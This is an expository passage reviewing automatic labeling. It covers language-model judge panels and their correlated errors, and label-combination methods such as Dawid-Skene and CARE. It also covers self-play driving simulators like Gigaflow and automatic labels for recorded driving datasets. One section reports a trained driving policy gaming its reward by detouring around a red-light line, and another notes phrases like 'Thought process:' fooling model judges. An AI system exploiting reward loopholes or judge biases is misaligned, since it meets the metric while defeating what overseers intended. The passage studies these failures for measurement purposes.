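A prompt can now replace a hand-written rule. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) describes an intermediate step, in which a language model writes the labeling functions as code. Some of these functions assigned the wrong label, and the paper used a few labeled examples to repair them. More often, the model labels each example directly. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) applies the full Snorkel procedure to images of farmland. Vision-language models label the images, Snorkel's label model turns their labels into probabilities, and a smaller classifier trains on those probabilities.

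Projects on harmful content tend to use a simpler procedure. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) labeled 1,341 examples of Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore, for six kinds of harm, including hate, self-harm and physical violence. They compared six language models with six human experts on 50 examples, kept the three models that matched the experts best, and took a majority vote for each kind of harm. Each model's agreement with the experts' consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fifty examples are too few to measure performance on rare harms, but they provided evidence of the models' accuracy that didn't depend on the models agreeing with each other.

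*Aegis2.0* (2025) used similar labels to train safety classifiers. Three language models labeled each reply in a conversation as safe or unsafe, and *Aegis2.0* kept the majority label and every harm category that any of the three had listed. The team chose the models and prompts by how well their labels correlated with those from WildGuard, an earlier system for detecting harmful content. This comparison won't reveal any kind of harm that WildGuard and the three models all miss.

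The largest of these projects, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), used six language models to label 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. It then combined the labels from the best three models by majority vote and compared them with those of 34 crowdworkers on a sample of 1,000 posts. Of the posts that people had marked, the share that the models also marked ranged from 68% for satire to 90% for speculation. The best combinations of models also agreed with one another more than people did, with a reliability score of 0.70 against 0.62. That could mean the models applied the definitions more accurately, but shared mistakes would also raise the score.

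A majority vote counts every model equally, even though some are much more accurate. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) found that 33 model judges and reward models differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 percentage points when picking correct answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. Their system, Weaver, discards the weakest judges and estimates the accuracy of the rest from their agreement, using equations of the kind derived above. It still needs correct labels for about 1% of the data to estimate how common right answers are. They report a 17.1% improvement over an unweighted average of the judges' scores. Weaver assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, which other researchers have since tested directly.

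### How many independent votes a panel holds

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 pairs, so Kohli could count a model as wrong when it differed from the human majority.

The standard way to express the overlap between judges comes from survey statistics. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

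effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if they are independent, meaning the correlation between them (ρ) is 0. Kohli measured a ρ of 0.391, which reduces nine judges to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent errors. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. With independent errors, the vote would have been right on about 94%.

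Better ways of combining the judges' votes barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote, and weighting each judge by its accuracy, measured against correct labels, scored 72.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the three most correlated pairs each came from two different companies.

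Some of this overlap may arise because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and nine models that read one differently from most people may not be mistaken. But on pairs where at least 80% of the human labelers agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. It had 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and included safety data. They gave 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences used in safety training, to six frontier models: three versions of Gemini, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

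| Panel on PKU-SafeRLHF | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All frontier models | 6 | 68% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight models together | 11 | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The mixed panel did best here, even though its average member was less accurate than the average frontier model. Weaker judges can help if they make different mistakes. On general preference data, however, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%, so independence doesn't always outweigh accuracy. Hossain and colleagues warn that effective votes measure lost information and do not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

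These correlations depend on the human labels being right. If the people who labeled PKU-SafeRLHF consistently preferred the wrong reply in one kind of conversation, six models that chose the right one would appear to share an error. The researchers found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels in general preference data hardly changed the correlation, but random flips don't imitate a consistent human bias.

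### Separating shared bias from the truth

A label model can try to account for a bias that judges share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the judges' scores depend on several hidden factors, including the quality they are supposed to measure and distractions such as the length of a reply. It separates these factors by finding patterns in how the scores vary together. The SVD version is for continuous scores, and the Tensor version is for yes-or-no qualities.

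The researchers tested it with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. Two of their datasets concern safety. In CivilComments, the judges decide whether a comment is toxic, and in PKU-Safer, they choose the safer of two replies.

| Method | Accuracy on CivilComments | Accuracy on PKU-Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.5% | 54.8% |
| MACE, another model of annotator reliability | 73.2% | 73.5% |
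| CARE-SVD | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9% | 73.1% |

Dawid and Skene's method improved on the majority vote for toxic comments but was little better than chance at identifying the safer reply. The researchers discovered this difference because both datasets came with reference labels, and a developer who had only the votes could not have detected it.

CARE also reduced some errors that the judges share. Phrases such as "Thought process:" can lead model judges to accept a wrong answer. In a test with that phrase, a majority vote accepted 67.4% of the wrong answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. With the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor still accepted 37.1%, compared with 55.8% for the majority vote.

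After separating the factors, researchers still have to identify which one represents actual safety. Zhao and colleagues normally choose the factor that explains the most shared variation among the judges. If every judge strongly favored polite wording, that factor could be politeness rather than safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the choice is in doubt.

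### Combining models for driving labels

Developers of driving systems have similar sources to combine. They can use rules that search recorded drives for particular events, and they can ask vision-language models to describe dashcam video, though these models sometimes report things that aren't there. *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined labels from three such models with an extended version of Dawid and Skene's method. Each model labeled clips from a set of 14 options, such as "brake", "yield to traffic" and "pedestrian crossing ahead".

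For each model and label, the system estimates how often the model reports the label when it applies and how often it reports the label when it doesn't. Suppose a model reports 80% of real pedestrian crossings and falsely reports one in 10% of clips without a crossing. Its report then multiplies the odds of a crossing by eight. If a model reported crossings equally often in both cases, its reports would leave the odds unchanged. These rates also depend on the scene, so the system estimates them by giving more weight to past clips that resemble the current one.

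Before combining the reports, the system reduces the weight of models whose errors are correlated, so that it doesn't count the same mistake twice. It also adjusts each model's weight according to how much it has contributed to correct results. Compared with the best single model, the combination reduced the number of wrong labels by 23% and raised the F1 score, averaged over the 14 labels, by 55%. These gains are relative, so the labels may still not be accurate enough for a vehicle to rely on.

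This procedure estimates the models' rates and the correlations between their errors from past clips with known labels, whereas Dawid and Skene's original procedure learns accuracy from agreement alone. It stops updating the models' influence when no correct labels are available. This protects it from the failure with copied functions, as long as new drives resemble the old ones. All three models learned from the same 1,000 clips, whose annotations another language model wrote from human notes, sensor readings and object tracking. People reviewed those annotations, but any mistake they missed could have reached all three models.

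## Labels from driving simulators

Driving simulators are the most accurate source of automatic labels for physical events. A simulator sets and stores every car's exact position, so a program can compute from geometry whether a car has collided, left the road or crossed a stop line. A vision-language model has to infer these events from pixels.

Gigaflow, the simulator behind the Apple driving policy described earlier, treats each car as a rectangle. To detect a collision between two cars, it traces the path of each corner of one car at every time step and checks whether any path crosses the other car's rectangle, then swaps the two cars and checks again. It counts a car as off the road if the car's center or any corner lies outside the shapes that make up the road surface. It also uses extra points just beyond the road's edges to detect a car that straddles a traffic island.

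Even these labels contain errors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found gaps in their map files, some less than a millimeter wide, that made cars appear to leave the road between two neighboring lanes. During training, they now count any point within 15 centimeters of the road as on it. Rare bugs mattered more as the policy improved. Suppose a bug registers one false collision per million kilometers. About 1% of the collision labels are false if the policy has 100 real collisions over that distance, but half are false if it has only one. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the remaining incidents and fixed the bugs they found.

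### A reward and its weights

Gigaflow's reward is the sum of the terms below. During training, each simulated car draws most of its weights at random from a range. The last column gives the fixed weights the team used for cautious driving in a long test.

| Event or behavior | Effect on reward | Range of weight w in training | Weight for cautious driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | fixed | fixed |
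| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Exceeding a limit on acceleration or jerk | −w per limit, at each step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Facing against the lane's direction | about −w per second, more at speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Straying from the lane's center | about −w per second for each meter | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
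| Reversing | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Driving forward along the lane | up to +0.0025 per second | fixed | fixed |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | fixed | fixed |

The simulator determines whether an event happened, but people chose which events to include, the thresholds, the ranges and the final weights. The cautious weights subtract 4 points for a collision at 10 meters per second and 1 point for running a red light. No measurement in the simulator could have produced that four-to-one ratio. The relative penalties also differ between benchmarks. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle, while the score in nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, doesn't count red lights.

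The policy receives its own car's weights as an input, so one neural network learns a range of driving styles. A car with a low collision weight drives aggressively. The cars around it don't receive that weight, so they have to respond to how it drives.

People also adjusted the simulated world to suit the reward. Gigaflow discounts future reward by 0.1% for each 0.3-second step, so a one-minute wait reduces the value of later reward by about 18%. At a long red light, the car could get more total reward by running the light than by waiting, even with the penalty. The team limited red lights to 10 seconds, a wait that reduces the value of later reward by only about 3%, and reports that the trained policy also waits at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

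### What Gigaflow achieved

In self-play, a policy trains with copies of itself. A single network drives up to 150 road users in each Gigaflow scene and learns from all of their experience, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The team made as many as 5% of the cars occasionally blind to other vehicles and as many as 10% brake suddenly for no reason, because they wanted a policy that stays safe even when other drivers don't cooperate.

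A full training run covers about 9,500 years of driving and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. All the driving takes place on eight artificial maps with 136 kilometers of road in total, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors for variety. The policy outscored earlier systems on three benchmarks, although the team had not trained it on any of them.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
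|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| nuPlan, a standard set of recorded scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, recorded scenes of eight seconds | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Waymax has no overall score, so the team created one from distance driven, collisions and road departures. The policy's collision rate on Waymax was 0.43% (the 187 collisions discussed earlier), compared with 4.59% for the best earlier system. Replaying the human drivers' recorded routes produced collisions in 0.61% of scenes. Most of those collisions were presumably artifacts of the simulation.

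In Gigaflow's best-known result, its policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometers, between incidents, defined as collisions or road departures. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometers in a study of San Francisco. But the policy drove in easier conditions than in training. Every other car was a copy with the same cautious weights, the team had removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, and each car perceived itself as slightly larger than it was, which gave it a safety margin. The figure therefore measures how safely careful copies of one policy drive among each other, and can't be compared directly with human crash rates.

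### The Tartu replication

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city with a reward modeled on Gigaflow's. The policies scored 29 and 30 on CARLA's official test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The better one collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes.

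Scale may explain part of the shortfall. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better policy trained on 57 years of driving. But on the CARLA benchmarks, this policy's collision rate with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Much of its lost score came from wrong turns and from running red lights and stop signs.

The researchers watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations and found that it had exploited a loophole in about 16% of them. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a car loses reward for touching the line. The policy avoided this penalty by steering into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. Under the published weights, a car loses at most about 0.25 points per second for facing against traffic and up to 1 point for crossing the line, so a two-second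 detour loses less reward than running the light. Gigaflow's reward has a similar rule and similar penalties, yet its policy rarely violated red lights, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

The other 84% came from training the policy on one definition of the offense and testing it on another. The Tartu reward used in training penalizes a car that touches the line while the light is red. CARLA's test also penalizes a car that crossed the line before the light changed but had not yet fully entered the intersection.

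Tartu has many more yield signs than stop signs, and its map marks both with the same kind of line. The researchers treated every such line as a yield sign and did not penalize the policy for crossing it. In CARLA, the policy often drove past stop signs. The researchers reviewed 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the policy yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

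The researchers also tested whether the policy used the lines at all, in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behavior changed in only one encounter. The reward penalized contact, and the policy learned to avoid it without learning who has the right of way.

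The policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another vehicle was approaching. Both vehicles braked in time, but then neither moved, and the route ended in a standstill. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The policies probably learned this because most of the simulated cars they trained with also lost reward in a collision and so had a reason to make room. Collisions in training depended heavily on both drivers. At least one car had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car.

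### Traffic that behaves differently

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested whether self-play policies depend on their training partners. It placed a self-play policy in 1,000 difficult scenes from real recordings and changed only what controlled the other cars. The policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 48.5 among cars driven by SMART (a model trained to imitate human drivers), and 38.8 among replays of the recorded cars.

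They conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. The replay result is weak evidence for this. Replayed cars can't react to anyone, and the score of a rule-based planner, which never trained with partners, also fell, from 29.1 among self-play cars to 20.6 among replayed cars. The SMART result is better evidence, because the rule-based planner scored slightly higher among SMART cars (30.4) than among self-play cars, while the self-play policy scored clearly lower. Still, the self-play policy outscored the rule-based planner among both replayed and SMART cars.

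Self-play can also produce too much caution. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps yielding or remains in a deadlock. Their method returns to an earlier moment in a failed drive and tries again with different reward weights, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle has a new or earlier collision or road departure, and it trains the policy to imitate the retries it keeps. This automatic check protects other drivers from crashes, but a retry that forced one of them to brake hard would still pass.

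### Conventions and 30 minutes of human driving

Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep right or if both keep left. Under a reward that only penalizes collisions, the two conventions are equally good:

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps left | 0 | −1 |
| Car keeps right | −1 | 0 |

Copies of one policy can learn to drive on either the left or the right without ever colliding with each other. If they learn to drive on the left, every label they receive during training is correct, but the policy will still crash in a country that drives on the right. A billion more simulated kilometers would not correct this, because they would not provide the missing information about what other people expect.

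A developer can add the convention to the reward, as Gigaflow does with its penalty for facing against the lane. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues argue in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that rewards designed this way take a lot of labor and break easily. Their own reward has only three terms: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road. The conventions came from recordings of expert drivers in Waymo vehicles.

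The researchers first trained a small network, the anchor, to predict what the human driver would do in each situation. They then trained a new policy by self-play and added a penalty for differing from the anchor:

penalty = 0.075 × Σ h(a) × ln(h(a) / p(a))

Here h(a) is the probability the anchor assigns to action a, p(a) is the policy's probability, and the sum covers all possible actions. Suppose the anchor assigns 90% probability to waiting at a gap and 10% to going. A policy that waits 10% of the time gets a penalty of about 0.13, while one that waits 80% of the time gets about 0.003. The penalty applies in the situations the policy reaches in simulation, including ones that never occurred in the recordings.

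The team tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. The table shows results among replayed human traffic, except for the last row.

| Result | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the policy's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Road departures | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
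| Collisions among copies of the policy | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Thirty minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The overall success rate hardly changed, because the car left the road more often. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose to 3.9% even though at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%.

Human data changed how the policy drove more than it changed its success rate. Without human data, the policy rushed through scenes in an average of 3.8 seconds and cut through narrow gaps. With human data, it took 6.4 seconds, kept larger distances and yielded at intersections. A standard measure of similarity to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3%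 to 2.0%.

The recordings alone could not have taught the policy to drive. SMART had an at-fault collision rate of 12.5% when trained on the same 30 minutes, and 1.6% even when trained on 52 days of recordings. The policy learned most of its skill from simulated collisions and road departures, and the human data mainly affected which of many workable driving styles it adopted. *SPACeR* (2025) had already anchored self-play to a large model of human driving, but Cornelisse and colleagues showed that the anchor needs little data.

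Some conventions appear without human data when the reward or the road layout favors them. The Tartu policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, but it stopped for people waiting at a crosswalk in only 39%. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of tests. A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be easy to add, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. Whether one driver yielded to another depends on what both intended, and the simulator records only their actions.

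### Recovering from mistakes

Simulation can provide examples of recovering from mistakes that more human recordings may not. Competent drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so a policy that only imitates them has few examples of how to return. In self-play, an untrained policy gets into such situations constantly, and the simulator labels each attempt to recover.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, tested automatic labels with policies that drive from camera images. Reinforcement learning from images would have been too slow, so they first trained a teacher policy by self-play with exact positions as its input. A second policy, the student, drove every car in a simple simulated world of colored boxes. The teacher labeled each situation the student reached with the path it should take from there. Finally, the team adapted the student's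 vision to real camera images.

NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark based on real images, scores ordinary starting positions separately from displaced ones, such as a car already off its normal path. The student scored 45.5 from displaced positions, compared with 38.4 for a policy of the same design that imitated human drivers. It scored lower than that policy from ordinary positions, 60.9 against 65.2. A more complex design showed the same pattern. Self-play therefore helped in situations that human recordings rarely contain.

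Practice in these situations seems to matter more than training alongside copies of the same driver. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, a student trained by plain imitation scored 18.6. A student that drove one car and learned from its own mistakes scored 30.1, and letting it drive all the cars raised the score only to 33.2. *DriveZero* (2026) likewise reports no consistent advantage for a teacher trained by self-play over one trained as the only learning car in traffic.

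### From simulated to real traffic

A collision label describes the simulated world exactly, but that world may not match the real one. In early Tartu experiments, simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, and the simulator correctly recorded that they had stayed on the road. The team added a limit on tire friction. They also had to randomly vary the strength of steering and acceleration, because otherwise their policies made no meaningful progress even in CARLA, another simulator.

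Simulated road users are simplified too. In Gigaflow, a pedestrian is a very small vehicle that moves by the same equations as a car. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play system, gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rules of motion, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) also notes that Gigaflow moves all road users the same way, and that it relies on artificial maps. Neither SHRED nor TerraZero learns from human demonstrations, so more realistic road users and maps still don't establish how people expect a car to behave.

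Simulators also simplify perception. Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive the positions of nearby cars directly from the simulator, whereas a real car has to estimate them with sensors that can't see behind walls and sometimes make mistakes. Rowe and colleagues came closest to real conditions by using camera images, but their training world has no debris, weather or changes in lighting. A policy can't learn to avoid fallen trees in a simulator that has none, however accurate the collision labels are.

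This research also hasn't shown how people would respond to these policies. Cornelisse and colleagues used replays in place of human drivers, and a replayed driver can't react by slowing down, becoming confused or taking advantage of a cautious car. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate for their policies that used human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because replayed cars cut in and left almost no way to avoid a collision. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their work took place entirely in simulation and does not yet support claims about driving on real roads.

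## Automatic labels for recorded driving scenarios

Recordings of real traffic contain the fallen branches, bad weather and unpredictable people that simulators often leave out, but they don't come with labels. A test car stores camera images, laser measurements and its own movements, and software has to work out what happened from this data.

After the drive, detection software finds the vehicles, people and objects in each frame, and tracking software links them into paths. Because the software runs on a recording, it can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. For example, a pedestrian almost hidden by a van is easier to find if later frames show her stepping out from behind it. Another program uses the paths to calculate measures of risk, such as how soon two cars would collide. Rules or a vision-language model then label the scenario, for instance as "cut-in" or "construction zone",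 and developers use the labeled clips to train or test a driving system.

Early mistakes usually carry through to the final label. If the detector misses a cyclist, the data contains no path for the cyclist, the program calculates no risk, and the clip gets the same label as an empty road.

### Time to collision

A common measure of risk is time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another in the same lane,

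time to collision = gap / (speed of the rear car − speed of the front car)

A car traveling at 20 meters per second, 30 meters behind a car traveling at 15, has a time to collision of 6 seconds. A rule can flag every clip in which the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold.

The formula does not detect tailgating. If two cars travel at 30 meters per second with 5 meters between them, their speeds are equal, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, the rear car will hit it in about 1.3 seconds unless its driver reacts. The formula can also raise false alarms. A driver who approaches a line of stopped cars at 10 meters per second, 20 meters away, has a time to collision of 2 seconds, even though braking at 3 meters per second squared would stop the car with more than 3 meters to spare.

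When paths cross, a program calculating time to collision has to predict where both road users are going, so the result is only as accurate as the prediction. The measure also needs an object with a definite position, and Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that it is hard to calculate for a flock of birds. Time to collision also ignores what the car would hit, so a plastic bag one second away counts the same as a child one second away.

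### Searching millions of miles for rare events

WOD-E2E is a public dataset of 4,021 clips from Waymo, showing situations that are rare in daily driving. To find them, Waymo searched its recordings with rules and with models that process both images and text. The rules used automatic labels from earlier steps, including detected objects, their paths and their predicted movements. Waymo used the rules to find events such as a cyclist losing control, an oncoming car cutting across the lane, or a road closure that forces a change of route.

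In a case study, this search reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of the results, roughly 2,070 miles or 0.03% of the total.

The 30% measures the search's precision but not its recall, the share of all rare and difficult driving that it found. Reviewers saw only flagged clips, so they never saw hazards that the rules missed. These misses are false accepts, because the search treated dangerous driving as ordinary. The true share of relevant situations is therefore at least 0.03%, and would be about 0.06% if the search found only half of them.

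Measuring recall would require people to watch driving that the search rejected, and they would have to watch a lot of it because the events are so rare. If the search missed as many miles of difficult driving as it found, reviewers who watched 10,000 randomly chosen rejected miles would expect to see only about three difficult miles.

Xu and colleagues also asked the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how unusual the scenes in several public datasets were, and WOD-E2E scored highest. The ratings are useful evidence about the clips in WOD-E2E, though not fully independent, since Waymo had used Gemini to search for some of them. They provide no evidence about clips missing from the dataset.

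### How often automatic labels match human ones

Bao, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Georgia (2026) have since added much more detailed labels to WOD-E2E in *AnchorReasoning*. They combined human work with several automatic labelers and tested each labeler against people before using it widely.

| Automatic label | Labeler | Examples compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Vision-language model | 7,450 frames | 100% |
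| Visibility | Vision-language model | 7,450 frames | 88.7% |
| Weather | Vision-language model | 7,450 frames | 83.6% |
| Road structure, such as an intersection | Vision-language model | 7,450 frames | 82.3% |
| Scenario type | Vision-language model | 7,450 frames | 76.5% |
| Type of vehicle | Vision-language model | 3,720 vehicles | 99.0% |
| Direction of an object from the car | Fixed regions of the image | 4,439 objects | 98.4% |
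| Color of a traffic light | Color thresholds | 11,318 lights | 97.8% |

"Scenario type" here means the kind of place, such as urban, suburban or highway, so the 76.5% doesn't measure how well a model recognizes hazards. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since people can also disagree about whether a place is urban or suburban.

Despite their high score, the traffic light labels have a more serious problem with yellow lights. In two of the three test sets, the color thresholds recognized only 42% and 59% of them. Yellow lights are uncommon, so these misses hardly change the overall agreement. Looser thresholds raised the share recognized in one set from 42% to 87%, but then only 6% of the lights marked yellow were yellow. The team kept the automatic labels for red and green lights and had people label the yellow ones.

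People also made the judgments most directly related to safety. They chose up to five objects per frame that should influence the driver, ranked them by importance, and recorded what each road user was doing and seemed about to do.

Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, tried to automate the labeling of hazards. They used 68 types of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path, from a large American study of everyday driving. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 labeled scenes from the self-driving company Nuro, then used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data the car's software had already computed.

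On 2,000 test scenes, the vision-language model had an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, and the smaller model, SCOUT, scored 0.80. SCOUT took 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Training SCOUT on 10,000 scenes instead of 80,000 lowered its score to 0.70, so the additional automatic labels were useful despite their errors.

Yildiz and colleagues treat the reference labels in this test as human ground truth, but describe them as the product of an expert-designed and mostly automated annotator. The scores therefore measure how well one automatic labeler reproduced another. The large model's reported 84.5% agreement on individual labels is hard to interpret. The model matched all the labels in 76.2% of scenes, so if the 84.5% covers all 68 labels, it must have been wrong on an average of about 44 labels in each remaining scene.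 That seems unlikely, so the 84.5% probably measures something narrower.

In the procedure they describe, software first selects "interesting" clips by measures such as deceleration and distance to collision. As with Waymo's search, conflicts that don't affect these measures would never reach the labeler.

A direct comparison with people is less favorable to automatic labeling. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains four-option multiple-choice questions about scenes from WOD-E2E. Human experts correctly answered 96.0% of the questions about images of dangerous situations, while GPT-5.2 correctly answered 64.5%. On images of normal driving, GPT-5.2 scored 75.7%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and may do better, but the datasets still contain labels produced by older models. For example, Bao and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to explain how objects affect the car in their more complex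 scenes. They reduced the risk of errors by giving it objects that people had already identified and by having people inspect and correct the results.

A model also needs views from the relevant cameras. In one example in *WaymoQA*, a lane change looks safe from the front camera, but another camera shows a vehicle approaching from behind. The *AnchorReasoning* labels cover only the three forward-facing cameras.

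### Traffic lights inferred from traffic

Researchers widely use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to predict traffic and train driving policies. It contains more than 530,000 nine-second scenes, with the paths of road users near a Waymo car and the states of traffic lights. In *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that 71.7% of the traffic-light states were missing or unknown, mainly because the car's cameras capture only the lights for its own direction of travel.

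Some of the recorded traffic light states were also wrong. At least one vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of the scenes with traffic lights, which is far too many to be real. In one scene, several cars crossed the stop line at high speed while the light was recorded as red.

The researchers wrote a program that infers the colors of traffic lights from the movement of vehicles. For each direction of travel, it calculates the average speed and acceleration of vehicles near the stop line, giving more weight to the most informative ones. Fast or accelerating traffic suggests green, and stationary or sharply braking traffic suggests red. If the evidence is strong enough, the program replaces the recorded color with the inferred one. It then chooses the best-fitting combination of lights that a normal American intersection could display. It also removes color changes that last three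 seconds or less and adds a yellow phase after each green. The program filled in all the missing light states and lowered the share of scenes with an apparent red-light violation to 2.9%.

This result is partly circular because the program changes lights to match the vehicles' movement, and the score measures how well they match. A program that erased every real violation would score 0%, which is better than a perfect repair would score, since a perfect repair would keep the real violations.

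Under the published settings, the program could erase a real violation from the data. Suppose a driver runs a red light at 15 meters per second at an otherwise empty intersection. The car's speed is above the 3.5 meters per second that counts as evidence of green, and a single car near the stop line gives a confidence of 1.0, exactly the level needed to overrule the recorded light. The false green would last more than four seconds, too long for the program to remove it as a brief error. The repaired data would show a driver crossing legally. Traffic moving on the cross street could prevent this, because both directions can't have a green light at once.

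Most of the corrections are probably right, since real red-light running is rare and several cars in a row seldom ignore the same light. The 2.9% also covers lights that were missing from the original data, so violations had more chances to appear in the repaired version. But the wrong corrections matter most for safety, because a developer who wants to teach a car to expect drivers who run red lights needs the examples that the program is likely to relabel.

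Yan and colleagues also tested their method in a traffic simulator, where they knew the true state of every light. The method was right 96% to 98% of the time. This test avoids the circularity, but it used one intersection, and they had chosen the program's settings from 960 combinations based on accuracy at that intersection. They do not report including drivers who ran red lights, so the test doesn't show whether the method would preserve a real violation.

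Better evidence could come from the traffic-light controllers' records or from people watching video of a sample of scenes. Outside researchers can't easily review the video, because the dataset provides processed image features instead of full camera images. A safer procedure would also review scenes where a label conflicts with the traffic. For example, Bao and colleagues' program flagged examples where a written driving plan disagreed with the car's recorded path, and a person decided what to correct.

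### From wrong labels to trained models

Errors in the traffic light data could harm a policy that learns by imitating recorded drivers. If vehicles often cross on red in the training data, the color of the light becomes a poor predictor of what drivers do, and the policy may learn to rely on other cars instead. Yan and colleagues did not train a policy on either version of the data, so they did not measure this effect.

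Automatic labels can help a driving policy. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan et al., 2026) used a Gemini model to describe recorded drives from the CARLA simulator, with no human supervision. The model received an image with the car's future path drawn on it, along with the car's speed and direction over time. It turned plain descriptions such as "the car is continuing straight" into more precise ones that mention gentle acceleration or a slight drift to the right. One network learned to produce these descriptions as instructions, and another learned to follow them. Together they beat the best earlier system by 4.77 points on a CARLA benchmark and by 8.04 points on its rare scenarios. Part of the gain came from the two-network design rather than the labels.

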